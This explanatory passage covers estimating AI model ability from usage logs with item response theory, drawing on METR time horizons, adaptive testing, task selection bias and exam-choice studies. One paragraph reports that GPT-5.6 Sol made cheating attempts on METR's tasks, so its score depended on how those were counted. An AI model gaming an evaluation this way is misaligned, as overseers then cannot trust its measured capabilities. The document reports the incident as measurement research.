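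The AI failed on 34% of both the easy and the hard problems, so its log would show a 34% failure rate whether people used it only for hard problems or for everything. Only a comparison with the humans, who failed on 22% of the easy problems, would reveal that using the AI for those was a poor choice.

Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that as AI improves, people who fully project human difficulty onto it will start using it later than they should, and then give it even the tasks that people still do better. They treat an AI's success on one of two kinds of task as evidence that it is better than people at both. The task mix would therefore change in jumps instead of following ability smoothly.

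The kind of mistake an AI makes can affect later use too. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expecting parents five real answers from a parenting chatbot, the last two of them useless. One group saw useless answers that reflected misunderstandings a reasonable person might have, while the other saw answers that were equally useless but stranger. Afterward, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles. Only 3.3% and 1.3% (about 15 and 6 people) used the chatbot within three weeks, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on the choice of link.

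In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) connect such judgements to a model's success rate in use. They treat that rate as a weighted average over questions, with weights that depend on the model because people choose what to ask after seeing what it can do. In one of their examples, two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model only arithmetic, but sees the second handle advanced problems and gives it all three kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model never fails and the second fails a third of the time, although it can answer everything the first can.

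Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions they kept their original estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that did lead people to revise. They then trained a small language model to predict these changes and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the results of eight models.

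GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more than 50% likely. It came last for a user who demands 99% confidence, but the scores at that level were close. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest at 0.392. The calculation also assumes that users have seen only one earlier answer. These results are therefore weak evidence that people get worse results from better models in practice, although the calculus example proves that this can happen.

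In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found less evidence that failures on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool. In their preregistered experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

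More errors led to lower bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). Difficulty may still have a small effect, but it looks unlikely to be as large as $0.05, the difference the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones. They also lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only after five errors and in an analysis the researchers had not planned.

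Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment saw a single answer before revising their predictions. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment saw ten attempts and a summary, and all the errors were at one end of the scale. That pattern may have been easy to learn, and a tool that fails only on simple diagrams is still useful for complex ones.

The bids also suggest that people respond too little to the number of errors. For someone who doesn't mind risk, the best bid is $0.50 times the chance of success, so average bids of $0.27 and $0.21 imply that participants expected success rates of 54% and 42%, after watching the tool succeed on 90% and 50% of diagrams, respectively. They may have been cautious partly because they had to write the prompts themselves and doubted their own skill. But if users of real products react as weakly to a model's record, those who move to a much more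 reliable model will at first choose tasks that are too easy for it.

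## Estimating ability when every model faces different tasks

If two models have the same failure rate, an analyst who knows how hard their tasks were can tell whether one is better. The method is item response theory (IRT), which works even if the models had no tasks in common, as long as all the task difficulties are on one scale.

### Ability from known difficulties

Suppose a log records whether a model succeeded on each of its tasks, and the analyst already knows each task's difficulty. Let xᵢ be 1 if the model succeeded on task i and 0 if it failed, and let Pᵢ be the chance of success under the Rasch model for a given ability a. The likelihood of a is the probability of the whole record if a were the true ability. Its logarithm is

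ln L(a) = Σ [xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

The estimate is the ability at which this sum peaks:

1. As a rises, ln Pᵢ rises at a rate of 1 − Pᵢ, and ln(1 − Pᵢ) falls at a rate of Pᵢ.
2. Each success therefore adds 1 − Pᵢ to the slope of ln L, and each failure adds −Pᵢ. Both can be written as xᵢ − Pᵢ.
3. At the peak the slope is zero, so Σ xᵢ = Σ Pᵢ.

In other words, the estimated ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number.

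Suppose two models each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks. The first model's tasks all have a difficulty of −0.85 and the second's all have a difficulty of 1.15, as with the user whose failure rate is always 30%. For both models, the equation is 100 × P = 70, so the estimated ability is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 above the task difficulty. The estimated abilities are therefore 0 and 2.

The same equation works for a mixture of tasks. If a model attempts 50 tasks with a difficulty of −1 and 50 with a difficulty of 1, and succeeds on 60 of the 100, its estimated ability is 0.51. A model with that ability would be expected to succeed on about 41 of the easier tasks and 19 of the harder ones. The estimate would be the same if the model had succeeded on 30 of each, because only the total enters the equation. But that result would be a good reason to doubt the difficulties, or the Rasch model itself.

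If a model succeeds on every task, the equation has no solution, because the expected number of successes approaches 100 but never reaches it. Analysts usually then add a prior assumption about which abilities are plausible.

### Easy tasks carry little information

The standard error of the estimate is

SE = 1 / √(Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ))

The term P(1 − P) is the information from one task. In the two-model example, the information adds up to 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 for each model, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.22. The 2-logit gap between the estimates has a standard error of 0.31, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.6 logits.

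| Chance of success | Information per task | SE from 100 tasks | Tasks needed for an SE of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 119 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

Tasks that are far too hard for a model give as little information about its ability as tasks that are far too easy. For example, on a hundred tasks that a model completes 95% of the time, a one-logit gain in ability adds only about three successes, while chance alone typically moves the count by about two.

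Difficulty adaptation can therefore make an ability estimate more precise. If users had given the second model the first model's tasks, it would have succeeded on 94.5% of them, and the standard error would have been 0.44 instead of 0.22.

The standard error accounts for chance variation but not for mistakes about task difficulty. If the second model's tasks really had a difficulty of 0.15, its ability would be 1 rather than 2, and a larger log would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The estimate can also be biased if users choose tasks using knowledge that isn't in the log.

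### A log cannot fix its own scale

The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change them.

This is harmless when all the models attempted the same tasks. The analyst picks a zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0, and the differences between models don't depend on that choice. But if the old and new models had no tasks in common, the log splits into two unconnected parts, each with its own free constant. Setting the average difficulty to 0 in both parts would amount to assuming that users had not moved to harder tasks.

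If both models succeed on 70% of their tasks, the log is equally consistent with ability and difficulty both rising by 2 logits and with neither changing. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help distinguish these cases.

An analyst can solve this problem by giving both models the same anchor tasks. Suppose the old model succeeds on 25 of 50 equally hard anchor tasks and the new model on 44. Their logits are 0 and ln(44 / 6) = 2.0, so the new model is 2 logits better. Its success rate on users' tasks is still only 70%, so those tasks must be 2 logits harder than before. Both estimates are fairly imprecise. The gain has a standard error of 0.52 logits, and more logged tasks can't reduce it because their difficulties are unknown.

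The alternative is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how the models perform, such as the time a person would need to complete each task. The measure's relation to difficulty must stay the same when the tasks change, which is a strong requirement.

### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each task a discrimination, s, as well as a difficulty, b:

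P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(a − b)))

For a model one logit above a task's difficulty, the chance of success is 62% if s is 0.5, 73% if s is 1 and 88% if s is 2. The equation for ability becomes

Σ sᵢxᵢ = Σ sᵢPᵢ

so a success on a task with high discrimination counts for more. The information from a task is s²P(1 − P). At its most informative, a task with a discrimination of 2 therefore provides sixteen times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5.

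Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the benchmark questions with low discrimination were mislabelled. If the answer key is wrong, a better model is no more likely to be marked correct. Vague requests in a usage log might also have low discrimination, since success would depend largely on whether the model happened to guess what the user meant.

The extra parameter lets an analyst stretch the scale as well as shift it, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves every prediction unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix a unit as well as a zero point, and scales estimated from two unconnected logs could differ in both.

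### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a set of tasks and introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes in early 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3.

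METR calculates the horizon from a logistic curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task and h is the AI model's time horizon. This is an IRT model with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability. The slope β works like discrimination, except that it varies by AI model rather than by task. Because the difficulties come from human working times, they don't shift when the AI models improve.

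The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than the horizon for 50% success. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's March 2026 figures were about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. These figures imply that making a task ten times longer lowers the logit of success by about 1.3.

Horizons this long are hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval looks less extreme in logits, covering about 1.4 at 1.3 logits per factor of ten. But few tasks in METR's suite are hard enough to narrow it. When METR released the current version of the suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

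METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended on how it defined success. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR's update for the last quarter of the year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

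The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. Without the suite's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks this is because the model is very good at the few public tasks that involve optimising a program or a machine-learning model. Leaked answers could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Anchor tasks for a usage log would similarly distort the estimates if there were only a few and they happened to suit one model.

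Errors in the human times affect comparisons between models less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is consistent with the identification problem, since multiplying every human time by the same factor adds a constant to every difficulty and every ability, which leaves the differences between models unchanged. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend, for example if METR had timed stronger experts on the harder tasks.

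### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

METR's curve assumes each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks. They fitted a version of the Rasch model in which a flexible curve converts human time into difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

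An analyst who used human time to adjust a usage log for difficulty could run into the same problem. If users moved from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, a straight-line conversion from time to difficulty would show a large rise in difficulty. A model whose failure rate stayed constant would then seem to have improved a lot, when it might hardly have improved at all.

Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length fully determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have succeeded in about half of its attempts at each task.

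Repeated runs of one task add less information than runs of different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, an AI model's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Users who retry failed requests create the same problem in a usage log, and an analyst who counts each retry as a separate task will get a standard error that is too small.

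Outside software, the link between time and difficulty may be much weaker. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of at least 7 meant the answer was usable without edits and counted as a success. Making a task ten times longer lowered the logit of success by only 0.27, about a fifth of the drop implied by METR's figures for Opus 4.6. Starting from a success rate of 60%, that is a fall of 6.6 percentage points.

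The slope stayed between 0.17 and 0.25 when Mertens and colleagues controlled for differences between workers, occupations and models. In about half of the job families, they couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same number of logits on short and long tasks, as the Rasch model assumes, but larger models had their greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

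Some of the flatness may come from the study's design. The workers reported how long tasks take, and random errors in those reports would make the slope look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues also kept only tasks on which GPT-4 expected a language model to save at least 10% of the time, which may have removed many long tasks that the models could not do. Even so, the slope differs enough from METR's that an analyst shouldn't apply a conversion from time to difficulty based on software tasks to office work.

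When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 logits. With a slope of 0.27 logits per tenfold increase in human time, this gain multiplies the horizon by about 40. With METR's slope of 1.3 logits, it would slightly more than double the horizon. When human time predicts difficulty this poorly, ability in logits is the safer unit for comparing models.

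### Common scales for many models

Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, gives models different questions but still places them on the same scale. They first fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six public benchmarks, with a separate scale for each benchmark. They then kept each question's difficulty and discrimination fixed and estimated new models' abilities from a few questions each. After every answer, the program updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question with the highest information at that level, so stronger models get harder questions.

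The method was tested on saved versions of six models from different points in their training. One measure was how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error in rank was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method with the same number of questions. The estimates also varied much less from one saved version to the next.

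The comparison works because results from the 102 calibration models had already put the questions' difficulties on a common scale. A usage log usually has no comparable data, since users seldom give the same task to many models.

As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is also based on IRT but isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time. It can therefore combine many benchmarks into a single number, but its units are harder to interpret. Any method of this kind can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results connect their benchmarks.

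### When one number isn't enough

Models with the same overall score can be good at different things. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives and Smaug was better at logical deductions about three objects.

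To represent such differences, Luo and colleagues place models and questions on a map and subtract the distance between them from the Rasch formula:

logit of success = ability − difficulty − distance

A model does better than its ability suggests on questions close to it and worse on questions far from it. Some of these patterns had little to do with reasoning. Two versions of the Mistral 7B model had nearly equal total scores, but one did about 30 percentage points better on a set of questions when the correct answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Removing the estimated effect of preferences for particular answer letters moved two models with nearly equal total scores hundreds of places in the rankings, in opposite directions.

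In a usage log, these interactions can make a model seem to improve when only its tasks have changed. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 on programming and 0 on writing. If its users move from mostly writing to mostly programming, its estimated overall ability rises, even if the analyst knows every task's difficulty exactly. Separate estimates for programming and writing would avoid this. Hofmann and colleagues' results also support using narrower scales. One scale per benchmark worked better than a single scale for all six, although adding more dimensions didn't help.

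Another weakness is the small number of models. The precision of a task's estimated difficulty depends mainly on how many different models have attempted it, and Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model repeatedly doesn't create new ones. If n models of known ability each have a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is 2 / √n. That is about 0.4 logits for the 26 AI models in METR's data and 0.2 for a hundred models. These are best cases, because most models will find a given task too easy or too hard, and models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes. A task that appears in a log only once has a single success or failure, which isn't enough to estimate its difficulty.

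### Slips on easy tasks

Under the Rasch model, an AI model almost never fails a task far below its ability. If its ability is 8 logits above the task's difficulty, the chance of failure is about 1 in 3,000. Real models sometimes fail such tasks, and each failure has a large effect on the ability estimate.

When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This happened because METR fits a separate slope for each model, and failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve starts lower on short tasks but stays above 50% up to longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon fell while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

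If the slope is fixed, as in the Rasch model, slips lower the estimated ability instead. Suppose a model with a true ability of 0 attempts 100 tasks of difficulty 0 and 10,000 trivial tasks of difficulty −8 logits. It succeeds on half of the harder tasks and slips on 0.5% of the trivial ones. The Rasch model predicts about 3 failures on the trivial tasks, but there are 50, so the estimated ability drops from 0 to −1.6. Usage logs may well contain many trivial requests, so this error could be large in practice.

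One solution is to put a ceiling on the chance of success. METR tried multiplying the predicted chance by 0.995, so that even the easiest task fails at least once in 200 attempts:

P(success) = 0.995 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

In the Rasch example, the same ceiling brings the estimate back to about 0. Without the ceiling, a failure on a trivial task pulls the ability estimate down about twice as hard as a failure on a task at the model's limit. With it, each trivial failure pulls only about a sixteenth as hard as before. METR based the 0.995 ceiling loosely on research into human reliability, which found that people fail on trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. In METR's tests on held-out tasks, the version with a ceiling predicted about as well as the original, and the version with a single slope shared by all models predicted best.

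A ceiling suits random slips but not fixed weaknesses. Testing a model on the same questions repeatedly can show which kind of error it makes. Suppose a model gets 98% of a set of easy questions right on a single try. If it always fails on the same 2%, it will get the other 98% right on all ten of ten tries. If it is equally likely to slip on any question, it will get only about 82% right on all ten (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

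Slip rates may also differ between kinds of task. If a model slipped on 0.2% of easy text requests and 5% of easy image requests, a single ceiling of 0.995 would be too low for text and too high for images.

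## How user choice differs from an adaptive test

Ability can still be measured when success rates stay flat as ability rises. An adaptive test such as Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking gives stronger test-takers harder questions, so strong and weak ones end up with similar success rates, yet the test measures their ability well. Usage logs are harder to interpret because users choose the tasks, and they often know things about a task that the log doesn't record.

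### An adaptive test, question by question

A test that gives everyone the same questions is less reliable, because many of them are too easy or too hard for any given person, as *A narrative review of adaptive testing and its application to medical education* explains. An adaptive test avoids this by repeating a short cycle. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* describes a version for testing language models on medical questions:

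1. The program picks the first question at random.
2. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability.
3. It then picks the question that gives the most information at that estimate. Under the Rasch model, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
4. It stops when the standard error is small enough or the test reaches its maximum length.

The following example starts with a question of difficulty 0 instead of a random one. The program's prior assumption is that abilities follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 2 logits. The most plausible ability a after each answer then solves

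Σ(xᵢ − Pᵢ) = a / 4

where 4 is the square of that standard deviation. A fairly strong test-taker might produce this record:

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.04 | right | 1.82 |
| 3 | 1.82 | wrong | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | right | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.69 | wrong | 1.33 |

A weak test-taker who gave the opposite answer each time would get the same numbers with opposite signs and end at −1.33. The strong test-taker got three of five questions right and the weak one got two, but their estimated abilities are 2.7 logits apart. On questions of difficulty 0, people with these abilities would get 79% and 21% right.

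As the test continues, the difficulty of the questions gets closer to each person's ability, and both success rates approach 50%. The program can still distinguish the two people because one gets half of the hard questions right and the other gets half of the easy ones right. Under the Rasch model, about 45 well-matched questions give an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.3 logits.

### When an analyst can ignore how the questions were chosen

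The program gives harder questions to people who have done well, so the selection is far from random. To see why this doesn't bias the estimate, write out the probability of the whole record. Each question contributes two factors:

(chance of picking this question, given the earlier answers) × (chance of this answer, given ability and difficulty)

The first factor depends only on the program's rule and on answers already in the record, so it has the same value whatever the test-taker's true ability. It therefore adds only a constant to the log-likelihood and doesn't change the ability at which the likelihood peaks. Selection of this kind is called ignorable because the analyst can leave this factor out.

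The statistician Rubin set out the general conditions for ignoring the reasons why data are missing in 1976. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied them to adaptive tests, skipped questions and exams that let candidates choose. For exams with a choice, Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, showed that standard methods generally need two things to be true once the recorded answers are taken into account:

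- The choice of questions doesn't depend on how the person would have answered the questions they left out.
- The choice doesn't depend on the person's ability.

An adaptive test meets both conditions because the program chooses each question using only the recorded answers. People who choose their own questions break the first condition if they can tell which ones they would get right, and the second if stronger people generally pick harder questions.

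Breaking only the second condition does little damage if the analyst has good difficulty ratings. When users give harder tasks to a better model, their choice of tasks is evidence of its ability, and an analyst who ignores the choice loses that evidence. But the model's chance of success on each task still follows the Rasch curve, so the ability estimate isn't systematically too high or too low. Breaking the first condition is worse, because the model is then more likely to succeed on the logged tasks than the curve predicts.

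*A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, by Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, makes a related distinction between internal and external selection. Internal selection uses earlier performance on the test, as an adaptive test does, while external selection uses information collected separately, such as a pupil's level of education. The analyst can treat everyone as a single group if selection is internal. If it is external, the analyst should allow for ability differences between the groups that received different questions, or the estimated difficulties may be wrong.

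Usage logs contain both internal and external selection. Selection is internal when a user sees a model complete a simple request and then tries a harder one, provided the log includes the first conversation. It is external when a user reads about a new model's benchmark results and brings it harder work. An analyst can account for external selection by estimating each model's ability separately instead of pulling all the estimates toward a common average.

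The same behaviour can stop being ignorable if part of the record is missing. If the user tried the simple request in another company's product, or deleted the conversation, the result influenced which task they chose next, but the analyst can't take it into account.

### What users know about their tasks

Users also choose tasks based on facts about the task that the text of a request may barely reveal. A programmer knows whether the code is tidy and has good tests, and an accountant knows whether last year's figures are in one spreadsheet or scattered across forty emails. These facts affect the chance of success even when ability and rated difficulty are fixed, so a choice based on them fits neither the internal nor the external case.

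Suppose a model has an ability of 0 and an analyst rates a group of tasks at a difficulty of 2. If the ratings were right, the model would succeed on 12% of the tasks. But users bring only tasks that are 1.5 logits easier than rated, so the real difficulty is 0.5 and the model succeeds on 38%. The analyst still assumes a difficulty of 2, so the 38% success rate leads to an ability estimate of 1.5, which is 1.5 logits too high.

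This selection on expected success flatters the model, whereas difficulty adaptation makes it look worse. The two can occur together. In the next example, users bring the old model ordinary tasks, but bring the new one tasks that look much harder than they are:

| | Old model | New model | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rated difficulty of its tasks | 0 | 2 | |
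| Real difficulty of its tasks | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Success rate | 27% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Ability estimated from the ratings | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The raw success rates understate the improvement by half a logit because the new model's tasks are harder. Correcting for rated difficulty produces a larger error in this case, overstating the improvement by 1.5 logits.

There is another way to calculate the bias, which doesn't require knowing how much easier the tasks are. Call a task a would-be failure if the model would fail on it whenever a user brought it, and a would-be success if the model would succeed. Take 100 tasks whose difficulty equals the model's ability, so that 50 are would-be successes and 50 are would-be failures. If users bring all the would-be successes but hold back 30 of the would-be failures, the log shows 50 successes and 20 failures. The odds of success have risen from 1 to 2.5,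 and the estimated ability is ln 2.5 = 0.92 logits too high. In general,

bias = ln(share of would-be successes brought / share of would-be failures brought)

If these shares are the same for easy and hard tasks, the bias is the same at every difficulty. The log then looks exactly like that of a better model whose users did not select, so the analyst can't detect the problem by checking whether the Rasch model fits.

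Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, simulated this with 3,000 test-takers and 32 questions. When 30% of the answers were missing and all of them would have been wrong, ignoring them overstated average ability by 0.96 logits, close to the formula's 0.92. When people instead skipped 45% of the questions they would have got wrong and 15% of those they would have got right, the bias was 0.45, compared with ln(0.85 / 0.55) = 0.44 from the formula.

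When an analyst compares two models, the bias cancels out if users are equally good at foreseeing both models' failures. But users who have worked with the old model for a year might hold back 60% of the tasks it would fail, and only 20% of the tasks that an unfamiliar new model would fail. The old model's ability would then be overstated by 0.92 logits and the new one's by 0.22, so the estimated improvement would be 0.69 logits too small. As users learned the new model's weaknesses, its estimated ability would rise even if the model stayed the same.

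Selection can also make a model look less able than it is. Some people do the easy parts of a job themselves and ask for help only when they get stuck, or turn to an expensive model only after a cheaper one has failed. The tasks they bring are harder than they look, so the ability estimate is too low.

### Two hours, 3.5 hours or 19 hours

Anthropic's usage data from November 2025 can be compared with the results of a fixed test. For each kind of task, the researchers compared the success rate with the time a person would need to do the task alone, then fitted a straight line to the results. The line reached 50% success at 3.5 hours on the API and at about 19 hours on Claude.ai. According to Anthropic, METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the conversations, was about 2 hours.

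One explanation is that users select tasks they expect the model to complete. METR gives models a fixed set of tasks, while users decide what to bring. Anthropic notes that users' choices reflect what they think will work, how much effort it takes to set up the problem and how much time they would save. If users avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, the success rate overstates how well the model would do on all the tasks they might have brought.

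The bias formula roughly shows how much selection this would take. With METR's slope for Opus 4.6, about 1.3 logits for each tenfold increase in task length, moving the 50% point from 2 hours to 3.5 hours takes 0.32 logits. Users would produce that much bias by holding back 27% of would-be failures and no would-be successes, which seems quite possible. Moving it to 19 hours takes 1.27 logits, or holding back 72% of would-be failures, which would require a lot of foresight. However, METR's slope comes from software tasks. With the much flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found for office work, holding back 23% of would-be failures would be enough even for 19 hours.

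The other explanation is that people on Claude.ai can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. Without corrections, it completes the task 35% of the time. If the user notices each error and has the model retry that step once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 90% of the time. The model's ability hasn't changed, and the user hasn't avoided any difficult tasks.

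Splitting tasks helps explain why the Claude.ai figure is so much higher than the API figure. The API data consists of single prompts and responses, so a user can't correct course within a record. But the tasks also differ. Computing and mathematical work made up 52% of the API sample and 36% of the Claude.ai sample, and software requests on Claude.ai succeeded less often than average. Some API records also come from the middle of longer sessions, so users may have split those tasks too. We can't tell from the data how much of the gap comes from each cause.

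The 19-hour figure is also a long extrapolation. The average Claude.ai task would take a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of conversations succeeded. If the line passes through those averages, it falls by about 1.1 percentage points per hour and reaches 50% at about six times the average length. A slope a quarter steeper would move that point to about 16 hours, and a slope a quarter shallower would move it to about 24. The choice of a straight line matters far more. A curve of the kind METR uses, with the same height and slope at 3.1 hours, wouldn't reach 50% until about 350 hours. The data support the claim that success falls slowly with task length on Claude.ai, but they don't establish a particular horizon.

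The API figure needs no such extrapolation, since success rates fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. But it does depend on the researchers' decision to fit the line to averages for different kinds of task instead of to individual records. Over all the API records, the success rate was 49% and the average task length was 1.7 hours. A straight line fitted to individual records has to pass through their averages, so if it sloped downward, it would cross 50% before 1.7 hours. That would put the API figure slightly below METR's 2 hours instead of well above it.

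Unlike METR's results, Anthropic's figures also rely on Claude to judge its own success and to estimate how long the tasks would take a human. If Claude missed some failures, both figures would be too high even if users hadn't selected which tasks to give it.

Anthropic adds that a better model might not raise the line, because users may give it harder versions of similar tasks. Two requests to fix a bug fall into the same category even if one involves a far larger program, and the time estimates may not reflect the difference.

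### Evidence from people who choose their own questions

Educational testing researchers have studied the same problem in exams that let students choose which questions to answer. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, asked students which questions they would prefer and then had them answer every question, which revealed the answers that would normally be missing.

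*A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes one pair of questions from the experiment, which had just over 200 participants. Only 20% of students preferred the much harder question, and they chose poorly, since they did far better on the easier one. Students who preferred the easier question did better on both questions than those who preferred the harder one. Stronger students were apparently better at recognising which question was easier, so they tended to choose it, whereas an adaptive test would give them harder questions.

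Thissen and colleagues concluded that an exam with a choice of questions can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. The year before, Thissen and Wainer (1992) had argued in *Choosing* that students' choices alone could measure their proficiency about as reliably as marking their answers. If so, the choices depend strongly on ability.

Students don't always choose in their own interest. Wang (1999), in *On Giving Test Takers a Choice among Constructive Response Items*, studied 18,462 students who took the 1989 Advanced Placement chemistry exam, a US exam for school students at university level. The more popular an essay question was, the lower its average score tended to be. Wang found that students of nearly all ability levels chose in similar ways, so a preference for popular questions among weaker students doesn't seem to explain the low scores. The popular questions may have been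 harder, though familiar because they covered the core of the course. The order of the questions also affected students' choices.

Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, reviewed the history of exams that let students choose which questions to answer and found that choice doesn't bring out students' best performance. They called it "anathema to standardized testing" unless the reasons for the choice are unrelated to what the test measures.

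AI users may choose better than these students did, because they can try a model many times and learn from the results, while a student usually takes an exam once. Even so, the exam results are a reason not to assume that users' choices always raise the model's success rate. People can prefer familiar tasks to ones with a better chance of success.

In a self-adapted test, the test-taker chooses a difficulty level, not a particular question. Someone who asks for level five may be confident or ambitious, but they can't select a level-five question they happen to know the answer to. So if the difficulty ratings are good, an analyst can still estimate ability whatever levels people choose. Users of AI models have more control because they know the particular task before they decide whether to give it to the model.

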